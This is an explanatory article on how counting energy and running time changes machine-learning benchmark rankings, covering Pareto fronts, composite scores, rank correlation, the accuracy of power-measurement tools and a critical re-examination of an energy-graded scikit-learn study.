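# Accuracy, running time and energy on popular benchmarks: whether rankings change when cost is counted

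## What a benchmark ranking is, and the ways time and energy can enter it

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed dataset or set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a community of researchers must adopt the benchmark as a shared basis for comparison. The scoring rule, or metric, summarises performance as one number. For a task such as labelling photographs, that number is usually accuracy, the share of test items a method gets right. A leaderboard ranks methods publicly by their score on a benchmark, and researchers call the top method "state of the art".

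Each result on a leaderboard requires both training, which fits a model to data, and inference, which uses the fitted model to produce answers. Both take time and electricity, which a list of accuracies doesn't show. Developers train a model once, or several times while they try out settings, but they run inference for every answer, so which of the two uses more in total depends on how heavily people use the model.

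### Why leaderboards came to list accuracy alone

The first benchmarks in computing measured machines. In the 1960s, buyers ran a benchmark program on several computers to decide which one to purchase. Machine-learning benchmarks have a different origin, which Raji and colleagues trace to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency. From the mid-1980s, the two promoted a "common task framework" for speech recognition and machine translation, in which enrolled competitors used public training data and submitted their prediction rules to a referee for scoring. Researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

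Anyone can score a file of predictions for accuracy on any computer and get the same result, but the file doesn't record how long the predictions took or how much electricity they used. To measure these, a benchmark's organizers have to run the method on a known machine. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dynaboard* that most leaderboards relied on predictions or on scores that researchers reported themselves. Their platform ran every submitted language model on identical hardware and recorded its memory use and its throughput, the number of answers per second. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the speed and energy use of the code they write, lists the machine and the energy-measuring tool in every row.

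In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argue that a ranking by accuracy in effect treats predictions as if they used no resources. They imagine a task on which a simple word-sequence model scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and a large modern one 92%. Many people might want a lightweight model that scores 85%, but whoever built it would gain no standing on the leaderboard, so few people would have an incentive to build it.

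In *Green AI*, a 2019 position paper published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers report efficiency alongside accuracy. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that 75% to 90% of them, depending on the conference, aimed for accuracy. They recommended measuring efficiency in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a model performs, because running time and electricity use vary with the hardware.

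The proposal did more to start a field of research than to change leaderboards. *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (2023) covers 98 peer-reviewed papers, with strong growth from 2020 on. *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) examined 20 common vision and language benchmarks and found no efficiency figures for 10 of them. There is still demand for such information. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer-science researchers about language-model leaderboards, and seven wanted to see costs, though the sample was very small and drawn largely from one university.

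### Four ways of counting cost

Suppose four methods answer the same test questions. The figures are invented, and the energy is for inference only. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second.

| Method | Accuracy | Energy per answer | Accuracy points per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100 J | 0.95 |
| B | 94% | 10 J | 9.4 |
| C | 90% | 2 J | 45 |
| D | 89% | 20 J | 4.45 |

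The order by accuracy is A, B, C, D. Counting the energy used in training could still change any conclusion about energy. If training C took one kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) more than training B, C would have to give 450,000 answers, saving 8 J on each, to make up the difference.

The most cautious way to bring in cost is to ask which methods are beaten outright. Write a(x) for the accuracy of method x and e(x) for its energy. Then x dominates y when

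a(x) ≥ a(y) and e(x) ≤ e(y), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method dominates. Here B dominates D because it is more accurate and uses less energy, and C also dominates D. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so those three form the front. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses a looser test, removing a model only if another is strictly better on every measure. The results differ only when methods tie on a measure. For example, a fifth method with 94% accuracy at 15 J would survive the looser test, even though B matches its accuracy with less energy.

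A front can be enough to settle a claim about efficiency. Nauen, Palacio and colleagues (2023), in *Which Transformer to Favor*, trained more than 45 image classifiers under the same conditions, most of which their inventors had presented as more efficient than the original Vision Transformer. The original was still on the front for three of the four cost measures. Some leaderboards now publish a front too. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which evaluates game-playing language models, plots playing strength against cost per turn.

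The drawback is that a model is either on the front or off it, however small the difference. *Tug of Watts* (Sudhi, Billi and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 variants of language models on medical questions and found nine on the front. One of the others was excluded because another model was about one percentage point more accurate and used slightly less energy, but each accuracy had a margin of error of about three points. A reader who looked only at the front would have discarded a model that may well be as good as the one that dominates it.

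Another approach is to set a minimum accuracy and choose the method that reaches it with the least time, energy or money. If the minimum is 92%, A and B both qualify, and B wins because it uses a tenth of A's energy. DAWNBench, a contest that ran from November 2017 to April 2018, worked this way. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) describes how entrants competed on the time and dollar cost of training a model to a set accuracy. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the target was 93% "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Earlier speed tests had fixed the model, which, according to *GenAI for Systems* (2026), gave nobody a reason to invent a better one.

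The winner then depends on the accuracy bar. If the bar is above 94%, only A qualifies. B wins if it is between 90% and 94%, and C wins if it is 90% or lower. A benchmark can also cap energy and rank by accuracy. Under a cap of 50 J, B wins and A is excluded. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) calls the bar a constraint and the quantity on which methods compete a metric. The same dataset can support one benchmark that sets an accuracy floor and ranks by speed, and another that ranks by accuracy alone.

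Dividing accuracy by energy removes the need for the bar. The order by accuracy per joule is C, B, D, A. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) uses a similar measure, correct answers per watt-hour, on which C scores 1,620 and A about 34. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) defines both accuracy per joule and accuracy per watt, which can rank methods differently. Watts measure power, the rate of energy use. If two methods are equally accurate and draw the same power, but one takes twice as long, the slower one has the same accuracy per watt and half the accuracy per joule.

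Ranking by the ratio of accuracy to energy favours methods that use little energy. If a method's energy doubles, its accuracy must also double to keep the same ratio, which is impossible for any method already above 50%. When accuracies are close together and energies are far apart, the ratio ranks methods almost entirely by energy. In the example, its ranking of C, B, D, A is also the order from lowest energy to highest. D ranks above A, although two other methods dominate D and none dominates A. On hard tasks, where accuracy is low enough to multiply, the ratio can favour a setting that is of little use. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives estimates for a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics problems, under various limits on how much text it may write per problem. Accuracy per joule was highest at a limit where the model solved 14% of the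 problems. With more text and considerably more energy, the model solved 46%.

The remaining option is a composite score, a single number that combines accuracy and cost by a chosen formula and chosen weights. The simplest version is

score = accuracy − λ × energy,

where λ is the number of accuracy points that one joule is worth. At λ = 0.1 the scores are 85 for A, 93 for B, 89.8 for C and 87 for D. A's last point of accuracy over B costs 90 J, so A wins only if a joule is worth less than 1/90 of a point, about 0.011. B's four points over C cost 8 J, so C takes over once a joule is worth more than half a point. Anywhere between those prices B is first, and no price puts D first.

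Ma and colleagues estimate λ from the models themselves in a score called the Dynascore. They sort the models by accuracy, calculate the change in the other quantity per point of accuracy between each neighbouring pair, and average the absolute values. In the example, the three values are 90, 2 and 18 J per point, which average 36.7. With equal weights on accuracy and energy, a joule is then worth 0.027 points, and the order is B, A, C, D. However, the estimate depends on which models are included. Removing D, which has no chance of ranking first, raises the average to 46 J per point and lowers the value of a joule by a fifth.

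Composite scores can take other forms. In *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks*, Fischer, Jakobs and Morik (2023) turn weighted index scores into a grade from A to E. Other researchers use a weighted distance from an ideal point, and Sudhi and colleagues use a rating based on concentric circles around such a point. A study can also use several methods together. *GraphInstruct* (2026), a test of how well language models generate graphs, applies a front, a quality threshold, a ratio and a cost-adjusted score to the same 45 combinations of model and prompting strategy. It measures cost in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads or writes, as a proxy for energy or money.

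### What it means for a ranking to change

A rank reversal is a pair of methods whose order flips when the criterion changes. Counting such pairs gives the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, Kendall's tau. With no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Four methods make six pairs. Between the accuracy order (A, B, C, D) and the accuracy-per-joule order (C, B, D, A), two pairs keep their order (B–D and C–D) and four flip (A–B, A–C, A–D and B–C), so tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. Spearman's rho, the other common rank correlation, uses the squared differences between each method's two positions and is −0.4 here.

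People who report that "the ranking changes" may mean quite different things. Sometimes the winner changes and little else does. Under the Dynascore exchange rate, B overtakes A and the other methods keep their places, so tau is 0.67. On a leaderboard of 20 methods, the same swap at the top would flip one pair out of 190 and tau would be 0.99, although anyone who picks the first entry would now pick a different method. In other cases, the winner stays the same and lower entries move. Ma and colleagues moved weight from accuracy towards throughput and memory on a sentiment-classification task with seven entries. DeBERTa, a large language model by the standards of 2021, stayed first, while FastText, a much smaller and older classifier, rose from last place to third.

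A second possibility is that many positions change, but only among methods that were nearly tied. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of questions, so the one-point gap between A and B could easily be due to chance. If ten methods are within a point of one another, nearly any new criterion will reorder them, and tau will drop even though little of substance has changed. It helps to test the accuracy gaps first. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* does this with a paired test, which is possible because all its models answered the same problems.

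The ranking can also be reordered wholesale, with methods from the bottom of the table moving to the top and tau falling to around zero or below. This happens in the example when accuracy is replaced by accuracy per joule, though with four methods tau has only seven possible values, so the exact figure means little. Tau counts every pair equally, regardless of its position in the table or the size of the gap, so it is most useful when reported with the winner's name and the sizes of the gaps.

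### Why a full ranking needs weights

Dominance compares methods without any added information about preferences, such as how much a joule is worth. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* presents this as the main attraction of dominance. However, it leaves many pairs undecided. In the example, dominance places B and C above D but leaves the other four pairs open, because in each of them one method is more accurate and the other uses less energy. Of the 24 possible orders of the four methods, eight are consistent with the two settled pairs, and the measurements give no reason to prefer one of the eight over another.

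Any score that rises with accuracy and falls with energy ranks the settled pairs in the same order as accuracy does. A ranking by such a score can therefore differ from the accuracy ranking only on the open pairs. In the example, accuracy per joule reverses all four open pairs.

Ranking the open pairs requires deciding how much accuracy a joule is worth. Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the units. Subtracting energy in joules from accuracy in points puts C first, but with energy in kilojoules the same formula puts A first. Ranking by accuracy alone is also a choice of weights, with λ set to zero. Ma and colleagues, who write that "there is no single correct way to rank models", give accuracy half the weight by default and divide the rest among the other measures, because an even split would favour degenerate models that are fast, small and mostly wrong. Readers can then change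 the weights to re-sort the list, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had recommended, arguing that no single order can satisfy every user. I find it hard to see a better answer, but most visitors will still see the default order.

Changing the weights can change which system ranks first. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) applies the Dynascore to search systems on MS MARCO, a benchmark for finding the passage that answers a query. With half the weight on accuracy and a quarter each on dollar cost and latency (the time one answer takes), the medium setting of a system called ColBERTv2 came first. With weights of 0.4 each on accuracy and cost, the small setting came first. The large setting did not come first under any of the weights tested. On a second benchmark, XOR-TyDi, which none of the systems had trained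 on, the large setting came first under the default weights and won most often overall.

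## How running time and energy are measured, and when they disagree

Energy is power multiplied by time, so a faster method saves energy only if its power rises by a smaller factor than its time falls. Suppose one method answers a question in 2 seconds at 300 W and another takes 5 seconds at 60 W. The first is 2.5 times as fast but draws five times the power, so it uses twice the energy (600 J compared with 300 J). Power varies during a run, so most instruments read it at short intervals, multiply each reading by the length of the interval and add up the results.

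Measuring running time takes only a clock, but researchers start and stop it at different points. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) lists four quantities that papers call latency. The narrowest is the time a graphics processor (GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern machine learning) spends on the calculation. The widest is the user's total wait, including queues and network delays. The four can differ by a factor of ten for one model on one machine.

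### Four kinds of instrument

Since 2011, Intel's main processors (CPUs) have kept running totals of their own energy use, which software reads through an interface called RAPL. These counters update about once a millisecond, according to Diamond and Stoico's *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026). Reading them once a second typically adds almost no overhead. At 1,000 readings a second, existing tools increased the test programs' running time by 0.25% to 46.75%, although almost none of the tools were built for that rate. The counters leave out separate graphics cards, drives, fans and losses in the power supply. Diamond and Stoico list a total for the attached memory, but according to CodeCarbon's documentation, the counters cover only the memory controller.

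NVIDIA's graphics cards have a built-in power sensor, which software reads through a library called NVML or through nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on that library. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 cards and compared some of them with an external meter. The sensor was usually within 5% of the true power, which is 35 W on a card drawing 700 W, whereas NVIDIA's documentation specified an error of 5 W. On any one card the error was almost perfectly proportional to the true power, so the sensor ranks two programs correctly by power even when both readings are off. Readings from two different cards, however, can err in opposite directions.

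Timing causes larger errors. On the A100 and H100, two data-centre cards, the "instant" power reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. Readings for one short program on an A100 ranged from 80 W to 200 W. When a test load switched between high and low power, the measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short pauses between repetitions, which shifted the load's timing relative to the sensor's, reduced this to below 5%. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), researchers have made their programs run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough readings. The problem is smaller for benchmark runs that last minutes.

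Software estimators combine readings from hardware power counters with assumptions. The best known is CodeCarbon, which samples power every 15 seconds by default. It reads CPU and GPU power from these counters where it can. Without a CPU counter, it estimates from the processor's rated power, and without a supported GPU library, it leaves the GPU out. It usually estimates memory power and has no separate estimate for disks, network traffic or cooling. The ML Emissions Calculator multiplies running time by a fixed wattage. On a single machine, its energy ranking therefore always matches the running-time ranking, even when the faster method used more energy.

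A meter between the computer and the wall socket measures the electricity used by the whole machine, including power-supply losses. It doesn't measure the energy used to cool the building or show which program used the electricity. Household meters are also impractical in a supercomputer. *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025) describes built-in counters for each node, or individual computer, in these systems. Researchers who have no measuring instrument use stand-ins such as FLOPs, token counts or, for closed models, price.

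### How far the estimates are from the meter

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked both estimators against a meter costing less than €10, with a camera pointed at its display. The test covered 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with one high-end graphics card. CodeCarbon's readings rose and fell with the meter's but were consistently 20–30% too low.

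The fixed-wattage estimate assumed 300 W, and its error ranged from −40% to +40%. It was too high for small models and too low for large ones, the largest of which drew up to 534 W. It therefore understates how much more energy a large model uses than a small one. Both estimators had far larger errors when the classifiers ran on the CPU alone. For one classifier, CodeCarbon's error grew from 12 J to 5,225 J. These are absolute errors, so part of the growth must be due to CPU runs using more energy.

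### The check of EA-HAS-Bench

A faulty measurement does more damage in a benchmark, because other researchers build on it. EA-HAS-Bench (Dou et al., 2023) is a benchmark for neural architecture search, in which a program automatically tries out many network designs. It predicts each design's accuracy and training energy, so researchers can test a search program without training every network.

In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) repeated the data collection with the published code. They trained 500 designs on one of a server's four H100 cards and connected a calibrated meter to the server's power supplies. To compare the meter with the GPU sensor, they had to subtract the power used by the rest of the server. When idle, the server drew 783 W beyond the CPU, memory and GPU readings. This remainder rose to 941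 W during a stress test of the CPU and memory, so subtracting the idle figure could have attributed up to 158 W of other consumption to the GPU. They used 811 W, the remainder measured while the server calculated large prime numbers.

The code should have collected a reading from nvidia-smi every tenth of a second, or about 118 readings in an average epoch (one pass through the training data) of 11.8 seconds. In 39% of epochs it collected ten or fewer, which made the energy figures for those epochs too low. Across single epochs, the correlation between the energy figures and the meter's readings was only 0.64. It rose to 0.95 when the epochs with too few readings were excluded. In a follow-up with 20 designs, where the code read the sensor directly through NVML, the correlation was 0.99.

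Over a complete training run, the correlation was 0.99 even with the faulty readings, though the energy figures were still somewhat low. A ranking of fully trained designs would therefore be about right. But many search programs save time by judging a design after a few epochs, and these could pick a design as efficient only because readings were missing. The benchmark's own figures are probably sound, since Kocher and colleagues believe Dou's team used NVML for the original data. If so, the fault would affect only people who rerun the published code.

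Kocher and colleagues also tested CodeCarbon's estimates of the whole server's energy use and found a maximum error of 10.3%. CodeCarbon assumed 3 W for every 8 GB of memory, or 750 W on this server, while the memory drew only 12 W. This overestimate offset much of the consumption that CodeCarbon doesn't cover, which kept the total error down. CodeCarbon's developers call the memory rule "not a good measure", and newer versions estimate the number of memory modules instead. When Kocher and colleagues replaced the assumed memory power with a range between the idle and stress-test figures, the maximum error fell to 8.9%. With the prime-number figure, it fell to 6.6%.

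CodeCarbon was about 10% off on this server and 20–30% off on Fischer's workstation, so a correction factor worked out on one machine can't safely be used on another.

### Whether to count idle power

Including idle power can change which method uses less energy. If the 300 W and 60 W readings for the two methods at the start of this section cover only the processor, and the rest of the machine draws a constant 100 W, both methods use 800 J in total (2 s × 400 W for the fast one and 5 s × 160 W for the slow one). If the rest of the machine draws more than 100 W, the fast method uses less in total because it runs for a shorter time.

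Whether to count idle power toward a job depends on what the machine would otherwise be doing. If someone switches a computer on for one job and off afterwards, the idle power counts toward that job. A server that is always on would use that power even without the job, though a slow job may still keep other work waiting.

### When time savings and energy savings diverge

A shorter run can use more energy. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of making benchmark runs more efficient. It used three models on two tests of social bias, BBQ and its image-based version BBQ-V, and measured energy with the counter on a single A100 GPU. Processing more questions at once shortened the run in all six pairings of model and test but saved GPU energy in only five. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on BBQ-V, running time fell by 23.1%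 but energy rose by 15.3%, so average power must have risen by half, from about 229 W to 343 W.

The same model shows the opposite pattern on BBQ. Storing its numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 made the run 7% longer but cut GPU energy by 17% and lowered accuracy by 4.45 points. With 8 bits, the run took 8.2 times as long and used 4.3 times the energy. Its average power was roughly half, so the 8-bit setting would look efficient if judged by power alone.

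These figures cover only the GPU. On BBQ-V, the larger batches used about 0.042 kWh more but finished 16.8 minutes sooner, so they save energy overall if the rest of the computer draws a steady 150 W or more. In the 4-bit case, the energy saving disappears if the rest of the computer draws more than about 520 W.

### Five runtimes on one board

A runtime is the software that executes a trained network on a particular chip. Ratul, Zhou and Yang (2025) compared five runtimes on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras, in *Accelerating Deep Learning Inference*. Singh and colleagues later estimated energy by multiplying the published power by the time per image. The figures below are for ResNet-152, a large image classifier.

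| Runtime | Time per image | Power | Energy per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT | 2.3 ms | 28.3 W | 0.065 J | 76.6% |
| TVM | 7.4 ms | 21.9 W | 0.16 J | 74.3% |
| PyTorch | 9.2 ms | 21.8 W | 0.20 J | 75.3% |
| JAX | 29.1 ms | 15.1 W | 0.44 J | 72.0% |
| ONNX Runtime | 285.5 ms | 14.2 W | 4.05 J | 72.0% |

TensorRT drew the most power but used the least energy, because its speed advantage far outweighed its higher power draw. ONNX Runtime drew half as much power but used about sixty times as much energy.

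On Swin-T, a smaller classifier with a different design, TensorRT was again the fastest, at 3.9 ms against 5.3 ms for TVM. But it drew 27.4 W against 16.0 W, so TVM used less energy, 0.085 J against 0.108 J. TVM was also more accurate, at 77.8% against 75.7%, so it dominates TensorRT on accuracy and energy, but neither dominates the other on accuracy and latency. The energy figures cover only the board. In a robot whose other parts draw a constant 18 W or more, TensorRT would use less energy in total because it finishes sooner.

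The differences in accuracy are surprising because all five runtimes executed the same trained network. With 50,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 4.6 points. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in numerical precision and the order of arithmetic operations. Ratul and colleagues suspect that differences in converting the model or preparing the images affected some of JAX's results. Similar problems may have affected other runtimes, because TensorRT had the lowest top-5 accuracy and ONNX Runtime the highest. Whatever the cause, a model's published accuracy may not hold for the runtime used to measure its energy.

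The energy figures are also less reliable than they appear in the table. Ratul and colleagues gave no margins of error, and they averaged power over batches of 2 to 128 images, so the power and time figures don't describe a single setting. Dividing power by each runtime's highest throughput gives a different winner on ResNet-152, with PyTorch using 0.023 J per image and TensorRT 0.043 J. TensorRT's energy advantage therefore applies when images arrive a few at a time, but may not hold for a large backlog.

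### Which differences are large enough

If each energy reading may be wrong by a fraction d in either direction, the order of two methods is certain only when the ratio of their readings exceeds

(1 + d) / (1 − d).

| Possible error in each reading | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| ±5% | 1.11 |
| ±10% | 1.22 |
| ±20% | 1.50 |
| ±40% | 2.33 |

This is the worst case, in which one reading is too high and the other too low. Errors that two methods share cancel out when their readings are compared. CodeCarbon's readings on Fischer's workstation were all 20–30% low, so a measured ratio above 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, is enough to show that one method used more energy than the other. When two programs run on the same graphics card, the sensor's proportional error cancels almost entirely if the runs are long enough for the sensor to sample them properly. The 15% rise in GPU energy with larger batches is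 therefore credible, but it would be doubtful if the two runs had used different cards with errors of 10%.

The fourfold increase with 8-bit numbers and the sixtyfold gap between ONNX Runtime and TensorRT are too large to be explained by errors in the table. TVM leads on Swin-T by a ratio of 1.28, so it would still lead if each figure were off by up to about 12%. A 5% difference between two methods measured on separate machines is very weak evidence of a real difference between them.

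The ratios account only for instrument error. On ResNet-152, switching the test from time per image to peak throughput changed the energy ratio between PyTorch and TensorRT by a factor of nearly six, which is more than even the worst row of the table allows for.

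## Ten classic classification datasets: one hundred experiments with scikit-learn

Scikit-learn is a free Python library of standard machine-learning methods. In 2023, Fischer and colleagues ran ten of these methods on ten well-known classification datasets and graded each of the one hundred combinations from A to E. Earlier research on efficiency mostly covered one application at a time, so this appears to be the first broad survey of classic methods to consider energy as well as accuracy.

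The datasets cover tables, images and text. The task in Covertype is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land, in MNIST to read handwritten digits, and in 20 Newsgroups to sort forum posts by topic. The other seven contain data on faces, speech sounds, loan applicants, blood donors and speed dates.

Three of the ten methods are linear: logistic regression, ridge regression and a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each multiplies the inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and picks the class with the highest total. The other seven are k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, a support vector machine, a small neural network and three ensembles (random forest, extra random forest and AdaBoost), which combine many simple models.

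Fischer and colleagues kept a quarter of each dataset for testing. On the rest, they tried 50 random choices of hyperparameters, the settings a user fixes before training, for every method. They checked each choice by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. This required training 250 models per combination of method and dataset, or 25,000 in all. They then trained one final model per combination and measured it while it classified the test data, on a desktop PC with a ten-core Intel Xeon W-2155 processor.

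The grades cover only that last step. Counting training would help k-nearest neighbours, which does little in training except store the data but has to search through it for every prediction. The comparison also uses only one setting for each method. A forest with fewer trees might have used much less energy with little loss of accuracy, but a search that optimises only accuracy, as most do, would not pick it.

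### From measurements to a grade

Fischer, Jakobs and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Assessing Energy Efficiency of Machine Learning*, had developed the grading for image classifiers. It starts by comparing each measurement with that of a reference method:

index = (method's value / reference's value)^σ

The exponent σ is +1 if higher values are better, as with accuracy, and −1 if lower values are better, as with energy, so an index above 1 always means the method beats the reference. The researchers chose a different reference for each dataset and tried to make it "as mediocre as possible", so that some methods would do better and some worse.

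On Covertype, logistic regression used 5.734 J, while the reference method, ridge regression, used about 7.69 J, or 34% more. This gives logistic regression an energy index of (5.734 / 7.69)^−1 = 1.341. Its index for the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines how many members of a class a method finds with how often it is right when it names that class, is 72.29 / 70.05 = 1.032. The paper lists the indices but not the reference values, so the reference values here were calculated from the indices.

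The next step is to divide the index scale into five bins, from A to E, with the same boundaries for every measure and dataset. Each method then has eight letters, one for each of these measures:

| Group | Measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Parameters (learned numbers in the model) | 0.4 |
| Complexity | File size | 0.3 |
| Complexity | FLOPs | 0.3 |
| Quality | F1 score | 0.5 |
| Quality | Top-1 accuracy | 0.3 |
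| Quality | Top-5 accuracy | 0.2 |
| Resources | Energy | 0.6 |
| Resources | Running time | 0.4 |

The overall grade is the weighted median of the eight letter grades. With the letters sorted from A to E, it is the one at which the running sum of the weights passes 1.5, half the total of 3. Energy, running time, parameters and file size together weigh 1.7, so a method with an A on all four gets an A overall, even if it has an E on all three quality measures.

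The letters and the reference value come from the EU energy label. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2014* (2019) bases a washing machine's energy class, from A to G, on its energy use divided by that of a standard cycle. Noise has a separate class. A companion law, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2023* (2019), sets functional requirements apart from the energy requirements, so a manufacturer can't get a better letter by making a machine that uses less energy but washes badly. Fischer and colleagues put quality and energy into the same median, so lower energy use can make up for lower quality.

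### The winners

The table shows the method with the best grade on each dataset. Where methods tied for the best grade, Fischer and colleagues listed the one that used the least energy. The reference's F1 score and the power in the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Winner | Grade | F1 | Reference's F1 | Energy | Time | Energy / time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | Logistic regression | B | 72.3% | 70.0% | 5.73 J | 30.3 ms | 189 W |
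| MNIST | Ridge regression | A | 85.3% | 93.6% | 4.30 J | 24.7 ms | 174 W |
| 20 Newsgroups | Logistic regression | A | 79.1% | 53.9% | 5.45 J | 63.2 ms | 86 W |
| SpeedDating | Logistic regression | B | 84.5% | 84.4% | 0.37 J | 2.8 ms | 134 W |
| LFW People | Neural network | A | 23.1% | 13.2% | 8.98 J | 56.6 ms | 159 W |
| Phoneme | SGD | A | 75.2% | 86.3% | 1.05 J | 2.6 ms | 395 W |
| LFW Pairs | SGD | A | 52.9% | 58.0% | 0.93 J | 7.7 ms | 120 W |
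| German Credit | SGD | A | 77.6% | 75.6% | 0.30 J | 1.6 ms | 186 W |
| Blood Transfusion | SGD | B | 75.9% | 75.4% | 2.42 J | 1.0 ms | 2,387 W |
| Olivetti faces | Random forest | B | 93.0% | 86.0% | 1.93 J | 26.6 ms | 73 W |

Five methods each lead on at least one dataset, and linear models lead on eight of the ten. Fischer and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere but that linear models are more likely than others to be efficient.

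On Covertype, the support vector machine is more accurate than the random forest, which is slightly more accurate than logistic regression. The grading reverses this order. Logistic regression and the forest both get a B, but logistic regression comes first because it uses less energy. It needs only 378 multiplications to classify a patch of land (54 inputs for each of seven forest types), whereas a support vector machine typically compares each new patch with many stored training examples.

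The researchers write that the support vector machine's better predictions can't outweigh its "immense computational effort". Under their formula, higher accuracy may never be enough to do so, because quality has only a third of the weight. A method with an E on the five other measures gets an E overall even if it makes no mistakes.

### Winners that are less accurate than the reference

On MNIST, Phoneme and LFW Pairs, the "most efficient" method is rated A but is less accurate than a reference that the researchers picked for being mediocre.

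On MNIST, ridge regression makes 2.3 times as many mistakes as the reference, misreading roughly 1,500 more digits in a test set of 17,500 images (a quarter of the dataset). It saves about 12.4 J over the whole test set, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for little more than a second. It is also twelve times as fast and has a thirty-fifth of the parameters, which could matter on a very small device. On a desktop PC, these savings hardly seem worth the extra mistakes.

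The LFW Pairs task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the winner scores 52.9%. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so the winner may have learned almost nothing. A program that always answered "same person" would use even less energy and could get an equally good grade.

Blood Transfusion, where the task is to predict whether a donor gave blood in a particular month, has a milder version of the problem. The test set should contain 187 of the dataset's 748 donors, and the two F1 scores match 142 correct answers for the winner and 141 for the reference. About 76% of the donors did not give blood that month, so always predicting "no" would do as well as the winner.

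### Energy figures that don't fit the running times

Fischer and colleagues label their energy column "power draw", but its unit is the watt-second, or joule. Dividing energy by running time for the Blood Transfusion dataset gives an average power of about 2,400 W. The processor is rated at 140 W, according to eTeknix's *Intel Xeon W-2155 10-Core/20-Thread LGA2066 Processor Review*, and although processors can briefly exceed their rating, they can't exceed it by a factor of 17.

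The researchers estimated energy with the processor's built-in counters, which update about once a millisecond. The SGD model finished in one millisecond, which is hard to measure with these counters, but one extra update would add only about 0.14 J at the rated power, and the reported figure is 2.42 J. More likely, the energy and the time were measured over different periods. The energy figure might include starting and stopping the measuring software, for example, or several repetitions of the run.

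The references' figures show the same pattern. Of the 20 runs by winners and references, the five that took longer than 60 ms have an implied power draw of 36 to 86 W, which is plausible. Eleven of the 15 shorter runs have an implied power draw above 140 W.

This matters for the ranking on Olivetti faces, where the random forest took almost four times as long as the reference but supposedly used 43% less energy. The reference's 3.39 J in 7.1 ms would mean an average power of 476 W. At 140 W it would have used about 1 J, roughly half the forest's figure, so the forest may have used more energy than the reference.

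The three linear methods allow a second check. They differ only in how they find their weights, so once trained they do almost the same arithmetic and should use about the same energy. But on Covertype, ridge regression used 34% more energy than logistic regression. On SpeedDating, the reference model is probably also linear, because it has exactly as many parameters (121) as the winning logistic regression. It took 12% longer than the logistic regression and supposedly used 2.6 times as much energy.

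Since energy also breaks ties, chance may have helped decide which linear method won on a given dataset. Three of the five leading methods are nearly the same at inference, so the finding that linear models do well is more reliable than the finding that five different methods lead.

### How the reference, bins and weights decide the winner

Replacing the reference multiplies every method's index on a measure by the same factor. The order on that measure stays the same, but methods can move into other bins, which can reverse the overall order. For example, suppose two invented methods, P and Q, are rated on three equally weighted measures. An index above 1.25 is good, one from 0.8 to 1.25 is fair, and anything lower is poor. The second reference uses 10% more energy than the first and is half its size.

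| Reference | Method | Accuracy | Energy | Size | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | 1.10 (fair) | 1.30 (good) | 1.30 (good) | Good |
| First | Q | 1.20 (fair) | 1.20 (fair) | 4.00 (good) | Fair |
| Second | P | 1.10 (fair) | 1.43 (good) | 0.65 (poor) | Fair |
| Second | Q | 1.20 (fair) | 1.32 (good) | 2.00 (good) | Good |

P wins with the first reference and Q with the second, though neither method has changed. This can happen even with a mediocre reference, because a method can be average on one measure and extreme on another. For example, the reference on Phoneme has 950 times as many parameters as the winner. On 20 Newsgroups, the winner has 2.6 million parameters and the reference has fewer than 1,300.

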